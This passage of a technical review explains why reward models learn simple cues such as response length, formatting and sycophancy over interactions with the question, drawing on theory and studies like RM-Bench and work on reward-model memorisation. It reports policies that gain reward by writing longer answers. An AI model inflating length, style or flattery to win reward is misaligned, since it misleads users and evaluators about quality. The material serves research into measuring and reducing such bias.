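AND has a leap of 1 because training can learn its main effects first and then the product. XOR has no main effects, so its leap is 2. This difference grows with the number of features. A parity of k features has a leap of k, but an AND of k features has a leap of 1 for any k. This is because AND is the product of the terms (1 + xᵢ)/2, which expands into a sum containing every possible product of the features, from single features up to all k.

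For a long conjunction, however, the first step of the staircase is small. With k requirements, all the products have the same weight, 2⁻ᵏ. If the requirements are independent and responses meet each of them half the time, the main effects explain a fraction k / (2ᵏ − 1) of the variance in the reward, which is two thirds for two requirements, 16 per cent for five and 1 per cent for ten. Only one response in 1,024 meets all ten requirements, so a reward model would need many examples to learn even the main effects.

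Unbalanced contexts turn XOR into a staircase too. Let x₁ be +1 for a refusal and x₂ be +1 for a harmless request, so that the right response has a value of −x₁x₂ = 1. If 80 per cent of requests are harmful, the average of x₂ is −0.6, and the value splits into two uncorrelated parts:

−x₁x₂ = 0.6x₁ − x₁(x₂ + 0.6).

The first part is a main effect of refusing, and the second adds only one new feature. The theory covers balanced inputs, so applying it here is an extrapolation. But it suggests that unbalanced data create a shortcut for the network and also help it learn the full rule sooner, if training continues long enough.

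The loss determines whether it continues in that direction. The theory uses squared error. Because the products are uncorrelated, a missing product adds the same amount to the error whatever else the network has learned, so learning a cue does not reduce the benefit of learning an interaction. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, each pair pushes the scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice.

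Suppose a cue picks the chosen response in a fraction p of pairs, and the model has learned to assign probability p to the response the cue favours. The average push towards an interaction that would predict every pair is then 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 before the model learned the cue. A cue that is right 60 per cent of the time reduces the push only to 0.48, but one that is right 95 per cent of the time reduces it to about 0.10. This may help to explain why Paren's networks learned parities alongside weak cues, while Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the slabs next to a strong one. But a push five times weaker only slows learning, and does not by itself explain a complete failure. A further problem for AND is that an additive scorer can already satisfy the loss on strictly ordered pairs.

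### What the theory assumes

The estimate for general leaps remains a conjecture. It assumes independent inputs without structure, a small and fixed number of relevant features, a fully connected network with random starting weights, and a new example at every step. The 2023 proof applies only to networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time on normally distributed inputs, and it mainly covers target functions in which each product contains the previous one.

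Text breaks the first assumption, because words depend heavily on one another. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that when training repeats examples, the minimum number of distinct examples needed is of order d^max(k/2, 1). For a leap of 4 and 1,000 inputs, that is a million instead of a billion. This may be why Paren's transformers often did better with repeated examples than with new ones.

The choice of inputs matters more for reward models. The leap is the number of features that training has to bring together, starting from the network's inputs. A language model receives words, not features such as "harmless request". The word "kill" occurs both in questions about computer processes and in threats, so judging a request already takes a combination of words, and judging a refusal adds another feature. A rule that is a product of two meaningful features may therefore have a much larger leap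 when measured in words. Whether a reward model has to make that larger leap depends on how far pretraining has already combined words into those features.

### Spectral bias

Simplicity can also be defined by how slowly a function varies. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of a single input. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. This tendency to learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency ones is called spectral bias. Small random changes to the trained weights also degraded the fast waves more than the slow ones.

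They suggest that a network needs large weights to produce fast changes in its output, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually. Networks trained on handwritten digits with noise in the labels also learned slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. Slowly varying noise damaged accuracy on clean data. With rapidly varying noise, the network approached the true labels before it began to fit the noise, so the error on clean data fell and then rose.

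Frequency and interaction are separate properties. A 7-slab feature varies fast along one input and involves no interaction, while the product of two continuous features is an interaction that can vary slowly. The two properties are more closely related for yes-or-no inputs, because a parity reverses whenever any relevant input flips, and no function of those inputs is more sensitive to flips.

In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues connect frequency with degree, which corresponds to the number of factors in a product. They prove that very wide networks learn the lower-degree parts of a function more easily when the inputs lie evenly on a sphere. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which the network's features stay fixed and training only reweights them. Abbe and colleagues show that methods with fixed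 features cannot take advantage of a staircase such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. They need at least on the order of d³ examples to learn it, the same as for x₁x₂x₃ alone, while a network that changes its features can learn it from about d examples.

This difference matters for a reward model if a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only the final layer. The model can then use interactions that the network already represents, but it cannot build new ones from main effects. Rahaman and colleagues' results also suggest that the representation matters. They found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape within the input space, so how hard a function is to learn depends partly on how the inputs are arranged.

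### Language models learn larger combinations later

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) examined the order in which transformers learn combinations of words. They use "third-order interaction" to mean a regularity among three words that pairs of words do not account for. These interactions are in the distribution of text, not in a reward, but a language model has to learn them to predict a missing word.

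The researchers made simplified copies of a text dataset, each preserving interactions only up to a fixed order. To do this, they built special transformers in which n layers can capture interactions only up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so versions with two, four and six layers were limited to orders 3, 9 and 33. Each version started from the same 620 real texts and repeatedly replaced their words, one at a time, until the texts followed the regularities it had learned. The two-layer version's copies contain plausible short phrases that do not fit together into sentences.

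Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer on the real texts and tested it on the copies throughout training. On a dataset of simple children's stories, the errors on all the copies fell together at first. The error on the third-order copy barely changed after 10,000 steps, and the error on the ninth-order copy levelled off after about 30,000. The error on the 33rd-order copy was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. They found the same order on Wikipedia articles, and in a small GPT-type model that predicted the next word. A weakness of the method is that the replacement procedure may leave traces of the original sentences in the copies.

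*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reports a similar sequence in images and text. In one experiment, researchers changed images as little as possible while making the averages and correlations of their pixels match those of another class. Early in training, networks often assigned the edited images to that other class. One classifier did so for more than 40 per cent of them after about 1,000 steps, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. The effect faded as training continued.

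For language models, the researchers generated text from the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or of adjacent pairs. They then tested versions of the Pythia models saved during training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models reached their lowest early error on the single-token text first, then on the pair text. Both errors then rose for a while as the models began to rely on more complex patterns. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work found that models' predictions follow the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples, across model sizes and architectures. They also warn that this bias is not simply another form of spectral bias, because it concerns the statistics of the data, while spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the learned function.

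The networks in all these experiments eventually learned more complex patterns, so the results are evidence of delay, a weaker effect than the neglect that Shah and colleagues found. A delay could still cause a reward model to miss interactions if its training ended too soon. But a language model has usually seen far more text than any preference dataset contains, so it may have learned many combinations of words before reward training begins.

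### What pretraining makes easy to learn

If a pretrained network represents a combination of features directly, that combination acts as a single feature. For example, the target x₁x₂ has a leap of 2 in the original features but a leap of 1 if the network already represents the product. Pretraining can therefore remove the obstacle that the theory describes, at least for combinations that help to predict text.

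*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily networks could extract different features and whether they used them after fine-tuning. Each task had a target feature that determined the label and a spurious feature that usually accompanied it. The researchers varied the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the target. In preference data, such a counterexample would be a pair in which the longer answer is worse.

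To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect a feature and computed the feature's minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the classifier. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. They first tested a small recurrent network that had no pretraining and read sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2.

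When the target was the presence of the number 1, which had a description length of about 290 bits, counterexamples making up 0.1 per cent of the data were enough for the network to ignore the spurious feature, the number 2. Another target, whether the first and last numbers were equal, took about 398,000 bits. This target is an interaction, because neither number alone indicates whether the two match. The network kept making errors on it even when a large part of the data contradicted the spurious feature.

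The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one group of tasks, the verb had to agree with its subject. "Are" is right after "the girls" and wrong after "the girl", so agreement is an XOR-type criterion. When no spurious feature competed, two of the pretrained models, BERT and T5, exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on all 20 tasks. A recurrent network that started from pretrained vectors for single words solved only 11. Fine-tuning began from sets of just 2,000 sentences, so the pretrained models almost certainly drew on grammatical combinations they had learned earlier.

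Spurious features still affected the outcome, including length, where the grammatical sentences were longer than the ungrammatical ones. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed before they relied on the target. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. It was weaker (−0.50) for GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of most current language models. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to use it even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations do not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, since they did not change extractability while holding everything else constant.

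A model can also represent a combination of features without relying on it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. The model learned to represent useful grammatical features early in pretraining, but it needed much more pretraining text before it relied on them over surface features. By analogy, a reward model might start from a network that represents whether an explanation suits the question, and still rely on the explanation's length.

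In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text otherwise. This was an XOR-type criterion, because whether a tone was good or bad depended on the prompt. In training, the target feature was accompanied by a spurious feature of the prompt, such as the word "review" before the rating.

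The policy needed more counterexamples (prompts with only the spurious feature) when the target feature was harder to extract. It scored well on counterexamples once they made up 1 per cent of the training data for the easiest of three targets, 5 per cent for the next, and 50 per cent for the hardest, which involved counting spaces. With many counterexamples, the policy's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Negative text is right for 75 per cent of training prompts if half have only the spurious feature and the rest are evenly split between both features and neither. Counterexamples can therefore stop a network from using one shortcut but leave it with a main effect instead of the interaction.

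The most recent evidence suggests that how a pretrained model represents its knowledge matters for how well fine-tuning generalises. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied 70 relations between facts in eleven language models. They fine-tuned the models on new relations with arbitrary labels, such as animals, and found that this learning generalised better when a linear function could easily read the original relation from the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Whether the model could recall the facts mattered less, and the association with linear readability remained after they controlled for recall accuracy and for how often the subjects occurred in the pretraining text.

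The final layer of a reward model is a linear function of this kind. If the pretrained representation has one direction for refusals and another for harmless requests, but none for refusals that suit the request, no weights in the final layer can produce the interaction. Fine-tuning then has to change the earlier layers to learn it, and a simpler cue may lower the loss before that happens. If the representation does have a direction for suitable refusals, the final layer can learn the interaction the same way it learns a main effect.

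None of these fine-tuning experiments trained a reward model on preference pairs, so this account of reward models is an inference. Researchers could test it by measuring how well a linear classifier detects suitable refusals in a base model, then checking whether reward models built on that base judge refusals by their context.

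## Length: a general rule with memorised exceptions

Length is the easiest cue to study in reward models trained on real preferences, because a program can measure it exactly. Language models write longer answers after training against a reward model, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this mainly to the reward models. Researchers had already noticed the longer answers by then, but had mostly attributed them to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

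### Reward gained by writing more

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy for each of three preference datasets, starting from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses to each dialogue, under instructions that made one better than the other.

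The reward can rise because the policy writes better answers or because it writes longer ones. To separate the two, one study sorted answers from before and after reinforcement learning into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after | Rise in reward | Rise at equal length | Share of the rise at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
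| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Longer answers accounted for less of the gain on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were already nearly at the length limit before training.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens n:

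r = 1 − |n/L − 1|,

where L is a target length somewhat above the policy's starting average. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model. Policies trained on the formula won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58, 58 and 63 per cent.

Any preference the judges have for length cannot fully explain the result. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48, 57 and 52 per cent of the time, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies. Training for length had therefore changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the Kullback-Leibler penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. The experiment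 shows that the reward models were no more useful than a token count by this measure, though they may also have learned something besides length.

### Which pairs the reward models learned

The labels favoured longer answers only mildly, and WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest preference for length, produced the reward model whose scores followed length most closely. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

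To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher the reward models scored the chosen response than the rejected one, for every training pair, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the reward models learned little from them. Among the rest, the chosen response was usually the longer one when it scored much higher, and usually the shorter one when it scored much lower.

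The reward model's scores on WebGPT correlate highly with length partly because the model learned little else. It predicted only 61.5 per cent of new pairs correctly. A correlation measures how much of the variation in the scores goes with length, not how strongly length affects them, so even a weak preference for length will produce an almost perfect correlation if the model learns almost nothing else. Noisy labels could have kept the model from learning more as easily as simplicity bias could.

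Singhal and colleagues made two changes to the training pairs that give more information about the cause. First, they discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every length difference. Second, they enlarged the dataset by a quarter with mismatched pairs. Each of these combined a rejected answer to the question with a chosen answer to a different question, and they marked the rejected answer as preferred. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, followed by the correlation between score and length.

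| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, as expected if the correlation came from the labels, but it reduced accuracy. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, although the balanced labels no longer favoured longer responses overall. Perhaps the reward model had learned to reward something that usually comes with length, such as detail.

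The mismatched pairs are more relevant to interactions, because their two answers differ in whether they fit the question. Adding them reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without loss of accuracy. This suggests that reward models rely less on a cue when the data force them to relate the answer to the question. A simpler explanation is that the extra pairs counteract the length cue directly, because chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones and so the preferred answer in a mismatched pair tends to be the shorter one.

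The direction of the length effect also depends on the data. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgments of harmlessness, it gave somewhat lower scores to longer answers, with a correlation of about −0.3.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

A reward model can get a training pair right because a general rule covers it or because training has fitted that particular pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, distinguish the two with a quantity called counterfactual memorisation. For a pair i with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response. Then

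CM(i) = E[p | i was in the training data] − E[p | i was not in the training data].

Suppose p averages 0.95 when the pair was in the training data and 0.90 when it was not. The memorisation score is 0.05, because training on the other pairs was already enough for the reward model to get this one right. If the second average is 0.30 instead, the score is 0.65, and the reward model gets this pair right only after training on it. A low score can also mean that the reward model fails in both cases, so Verhoeven and colleagues also report the two averages.

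Estimating the averages takes many reward models, so the researchers drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained one model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. The researchers divided the data by person, so each subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them.

The first dataset, PRISM, contains 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people around the world, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. (It is unrelated to the reward-model training method of the same name.) The second is the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. Each person chose the best of four answers, all written by one language model.

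Verhoeven and colleagues trained the reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for three passes over the preference pairs. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass, at 65 per cent on PRISM and 72 per cent on Community Alignment, and fell to 63 and 69 per cent by the end. They trained past this peak to study memorisation, so a reward model trained for practical use would probably memorise less.

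To find out which pairs the reward models memorised, the researchers annotated each response with 84 features. These cover length and complexity (9), behaviours such as complying, refusing or adding a disclaimer (16), emotion (28), conversational moves such as apologising or asking a question (23), politeness (4), sycophancy (3) and how far the response presents its author as human (1). For each pair, the researchers calculated how the chosen and rejected responses differed on every feature, and added information from the datasets about the users and the language models.

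A small network then learned to use these differences to predict each pair's memorisation score and the two averages behind it. Its predictions explained 39 per cent of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33 per cent on Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, to see which features mattered.

### A rule for new pairs and exceptions for old ones

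The reward models learned that longer answers are better and memorised the pairs that broke this rule. Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for pairs the models had not seen as for pairs in their training data. Their average contribution was 0.36 for unseen pairs and 0.15 for seen pairs on PRISM, and 0.20 and 0.10 on Community Alignment. When the chosen answer was longer or more complex than the rejected one, the models tended to predict the preference without training on that pair, so memorisation was low. It was high for pairs where the chosen answer was shorter or simpler.

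Compliance followed the same pattern. The reward models generalised to pairs in which the preferred answer did what the user asked, but had to memorise pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal.

In a second analysis, Verhoeven and colleagues looked for features without choosing a list in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal representations into a small number of recurring patterns, on the difference between the two responses in each pair. Another language model then described each pattern in words. On PRISM, in the pairs that reward models got right with or without training, the chosen answers were long and neutral and complied fully with the request. In the most strongly memorised pairs, the chosen answer was brief, sometimes a single word. On Community Alignment the patterns were much harder to tell apart, probably because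 one language model wrote all the answers.

Reward models memorised many pairs for reasons that have little to do with length, which was not the strongest influence on memorisation in either dataset. On PRISM, which language models wrote the answers mattered most, followed by the gap between the user's two ratings. On Community Alignment, the strength of the preference mattered most, followed by characteristics of the users, especially a level of education that coincided almost exactly with a second round of recruitment.

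The effect of strong preferences is odd, because a general rule should work best on pairs with an obvious winner. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that training easily lowers the loss by widening the score gap in pairs that are already easy to rank. On PRISM, the result is partly due to the loss itself, which took into account the difference between the user's ratings. The effect still appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

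### What the pattern can and cannot establish

If a reward model has learned a main effect but not when it fails, exceptions should have higher memorisation scores than pairs that follow the rule. Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer answers are better, and gives the longer answer in any new pair a probability of 0.7. Suppose also that repeated training raises the chosen response's probability to 0.95 in every training pair. A pair that follows the rule then has a memorisation score of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and an exception, where the shorter answer was chosen, has a score of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

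A reward model that had learned when short answers are better might give a one-word answer a probability of 0.7 in a new pair where the question calls for one. Such a pair would then have a score of 0.25, the same as a pair that follows the rule. The high scores for brief chosen answers therefore suggest that the reward models had not learned the interaction. Shah and colleagues' networks, trained with a noisy linear feature, similarly fitted most of the ambiguous training examples, but this did not help them on new ones.

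However, a perfect learner would also produce this pattern if the exceptions followed no rule. An annotator may prefer the short answer by accident, or out of a personal taste for brevity. The second possibility matters more when the data is divided by person, because a subset that excludes a user who likes short answers excludes all of that user's pairs. The reward model never receives the user's identity, so it could not have predicted this preference however well it combined features of the question and the answer. The memorisation scores do not distinguish these cases from questions that clearly call for a short answer.

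The findings are also correlational, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not shorten an answer while keeping the rest of it fixed. Other differences between short and long answers may contribute. The average for unseen pairs is noisy because it comes from only five reward models per pair.

The fine-tuning method is another limitation. Verhoeven and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small added matrices that made up 2 per cent of the parameters, instead of updating the whole network. According to most of the earlier studies they cite, this leads to less memorisation than full fine-tuning at the same level of performance. They also repeated a reduced version of the experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model, where each pair was in eight training sets and missing from two. The scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model. The larger model memorised slightly more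 and did little better on unseen pairs. They draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### Length as a sign of information

People often want longer answers, so a preference for length is not always a shortcut. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF (2025)* proposes a way to remove length bias but leaves open whether human preference depends on length, noting that some users explicitly ask for more detail.

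Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters because longer answers usually contain more information. They divide the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers correctness, consistency and the like, and "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy. To test this, they had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers against the ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times, which are longer but contain no new information, lost more often than they won. So did wordy answers full of loosely related details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to ordinary ones.

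Hu and colleagues also scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09 respectively, and all ten models ranked concise answers lowest and detailed answers highest. The main effect of length was in the same direction for human evaluators, although Hu and colleagues describe the models' preference as length bias. Against ordinary answers, concise ones won 10.8 per cent of human comparisons and detailed ones won 61.6 per cent.

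Subtracting the effect of length can make an evaluation worse. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions, has a "length-controlled" win rate that statistically removes the estimated effect of length. For concise answers, this adjustment raised the win rate from 16.0 to 35.2 per cent, much further from the human evaluators' 10.8 per cent. For detailed answers, it lowered the rate from 65.8 to 54.1 per cent, compared with the human evaluators' 61.6 per cent.

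These averages don't show how a judge treats a particular question. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred the more verbose of two answers, while people preferred the more concise one because such a simple question did not need a long discussion. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorise exceptions of this kind. Hu and colleagues' formula cannot fully account for this example, because it adds information mass to desirability and gives extra information the same value for every question.

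### A weight on length that depends on the question

Suppose the two answers to each question differ only in length, and people prefer the longer one for 70 per cent of questions and the shorter one for the rest. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher is right on 70 per cent of pairs. Removing this main effect of length from its score lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent, because the model can no longer distinguish the answers, and doesn't teach it the interaction between question and length.

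Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built this interaction into a reward model. Their score has the form

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y).

Extra terms in the loss push ℓ to correlate with response length and q to be uncorrelated with it. The weight w depends only on the prompt, so length can count towards the reward for one question and not for another. Bu and colleagues trained this model on WebGPT, starting from the language model Vicuna-7B. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, a model trained on pairs balanced for length, and Odin, which learns a separate length score and then discards it.

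| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Weight depends on the prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both methods of removing length lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The ordinary reward model was wrong on nearly two thirds of the pairs in which the shorter answer won, which is worse than guessing. The prompt-dependent weight reduced these errors and added fewer errors elsewhere than the other two methods.

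Bu and colleagues call the questions in the last two columns "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive", but they sorted the pairs only by which answer had won. A question therefore counts as length-neutral even if its short answer won by chance. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring dependence on context. They took questions from four online forums, on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice, lengthened or shortened the answers, and measured how much this changed each reward model's accuracy. The ordinary reward model depended heavily on length in all four forums. The new model's dependence on length varied between forums, roughly in line with how closely human ratings there followed length.

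Policies trained on the reward models showed the same differences. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model averaged 261 tokens per response, and the one trained on the prompt-dependent version averaged 228. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy won 37 per cent of comparisons with the first and lost 28 per cent. The policies trained on balanced pairs and on Odin lost more comparisons than they won.

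Removing the length effect does not always do harm. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration (2024)* corrects finished reward models' scores for length and reports that this worked for three types of judge. *One Bias After Another (2026)* reports that developers have trained some newer reward models to have no length bias. But Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but made them overconfident and less accurate.

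Bu and colleagues' comparison comes close to testing the causal claim about simplicity bias. The ordinary reward model had the same preference pairs and pretrained network as the modified one, and the Bradley-Terry loss allowed it to learn to weigh length differently for different questions. Yet accuracy rose by a point only when the designers supplied the product of length and question. This is some evidence that ordinary training missed an interaction it could have learned, although the extra loss terms may account for part of the gain.

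However, the new version did not consistently beat the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model was more accurate with Llama-3-8B as the base (64.5 against 63.3 per cent) and slightly more accurate with Vicuna-13B (63.3 against 62.9). It also did better on questions from Stack, while the new version did better on a set of multi-turn dialogues. If most exceptions to "longer is better" depended on the question in a way that reward models could learn, supplying the interaction should have helped more. Either many of these exceptions are noise or personal taste, or a single weight for each question is too crude to capture them.

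## Formatting and tone against correctness

Preference data rarely show whether a long answer was preferred for its quality or its length, because longer answers are often better. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing answers they know to be right or wrong, presenting the same content in plain and elaborate styles, and checking which version a reward model scores higher.

### Right and wrong answers in three styles

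*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, with 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a good and a bad response. GPT-4o wrote most of both kinds, so a reward model cannot find the good response by recognising the style of a stronger writer. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and used reference solutions and unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the good response either refuses a harmful request or answers one that only sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

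Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. Pairing each style of the good response with each style of the bad one gives nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three splits.

| | Bad, concise | Bad, detailed | Bad, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
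| Good, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Good, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard split, the bad response always has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that favors elaborate style gets these pairs wrong. The difference in length between styles is large in chat, where good responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the formatted one. It is much smaller in code, where the averages are 503 and 664 tokens.

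In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect version with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect version's score to 4.66.

### An overweighted cue or a missed interaction

A reward model can score style wrongly in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose it adds 1 to the score of any answer with bullet points. If bullet points are worth 0.2 for every question, the reward model overweights a cue, and lowering one number corrects the mistake. If they are worth +1 in a recipe and −1 in a condolence letter, the reward model misses an interaction between formatting and the type of text. No single weight is right for both, and lowering it makes the scores more accurate for letters but less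 accurate for recipes.

The hard split mainly detects reward models that give too much weight to cues such as style. In chat, maths and code, the correct answer should win whatever the styles, so a score that adds a large amount for correctness and a small amount for style ranks all nine pairs correctly. This holds even if style has value only in correct answers. Suppose the true reward is z₁ + s·z₁z₂, where z₁ is correctness and z₂ is an elaborate style. If the features are balanced and independent, the best additive fit gives correctness a weight of 1 + s/2 and style a weight of s/2, so a plain correct answer still beats an elaborate wrong one by 1. A reward model that fails on the hard split must therefore give style too much weight relative to correctness, and missing this interaction alone would not cause the failure.

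The normal split measures whether a reward model scores the better answer higher when style doesn't help. This often requires an interaction between question and answer, since "56" is right for 7 × 8 and wrong for 7 × 9. But a false statement about quantum physics is false under any question, so the normal split doesn't isolate interactions either.

### Scores in 2024 and since

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average score, ranked 89.0 per cent of easy pairs correctly, 74.7 per cent of normal pairs and 46.6 per cent of hard pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4 per cent in maths and 30.7 per cent in code.

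A simple additive model comes close to these three averages. Suppose that the good response's lead from correctness varies between pairs along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1, and that an elaborate style adds s to whichever response has it. The accuracies are then

Easy = Φ(m + s), Normal = Φ(m), Hard = Φ(m − s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 0.67 and s = 0.65, they come to about 91, 75 and 51 per cent. By this rough estimate, which lumps four different domains together, an elaborate style was worth about as much to the reward model as a correct answer. The measured averages give no sign of an interaction, because a sum of two effects nearly reproduces them.

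A model can score well on hard pairs without having good judgement, so its scores on all three splits have to be read together. Another model among the top twenty, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 69.4 per cent on hard pairs but only 57.5 per cent on easy ones, so it seems to have favoured plain answers.

The best reward models now score well above the low results of 2024. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large curated dataset, and an experimental version with 8 billion parameters reached 97.6 per cent on easy pairs, 96.9 on normal and 93.5 on hard. They used only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a model trained by gradient methods on that loss can avoid a strong style bias. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5 per cent over the three splits for an evaluator built on Qwen3.5-27B.

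Reward models still do much worse when they have to generalise across different preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with 1,097 cases, each with four responses in controlled styles and about twelve prompts, including paraphrases. The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97 per cent of pairs correctly and picked the best response in 49.27 per cent of cases. The design suggests that the best style changes with the prompt. If so, a reward model cannot succeed by ignoring style, whereas in most of RM-Bench ignoring style is enough to avoid the errors it causes.

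### Pairs that differ in one cue

RM-Bench varies style and correctness together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured the effect of single cues by comparing pairs of answers meant to differ in only one cue. The five cues were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model first rewrote an answer to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

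Researchers tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges on 100 questions for each cue, such as structure or length, and collected three human judgements of each pair of answers. The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer one in 60.1 per cent. Averaged over the cues, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. The presence of a cue had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

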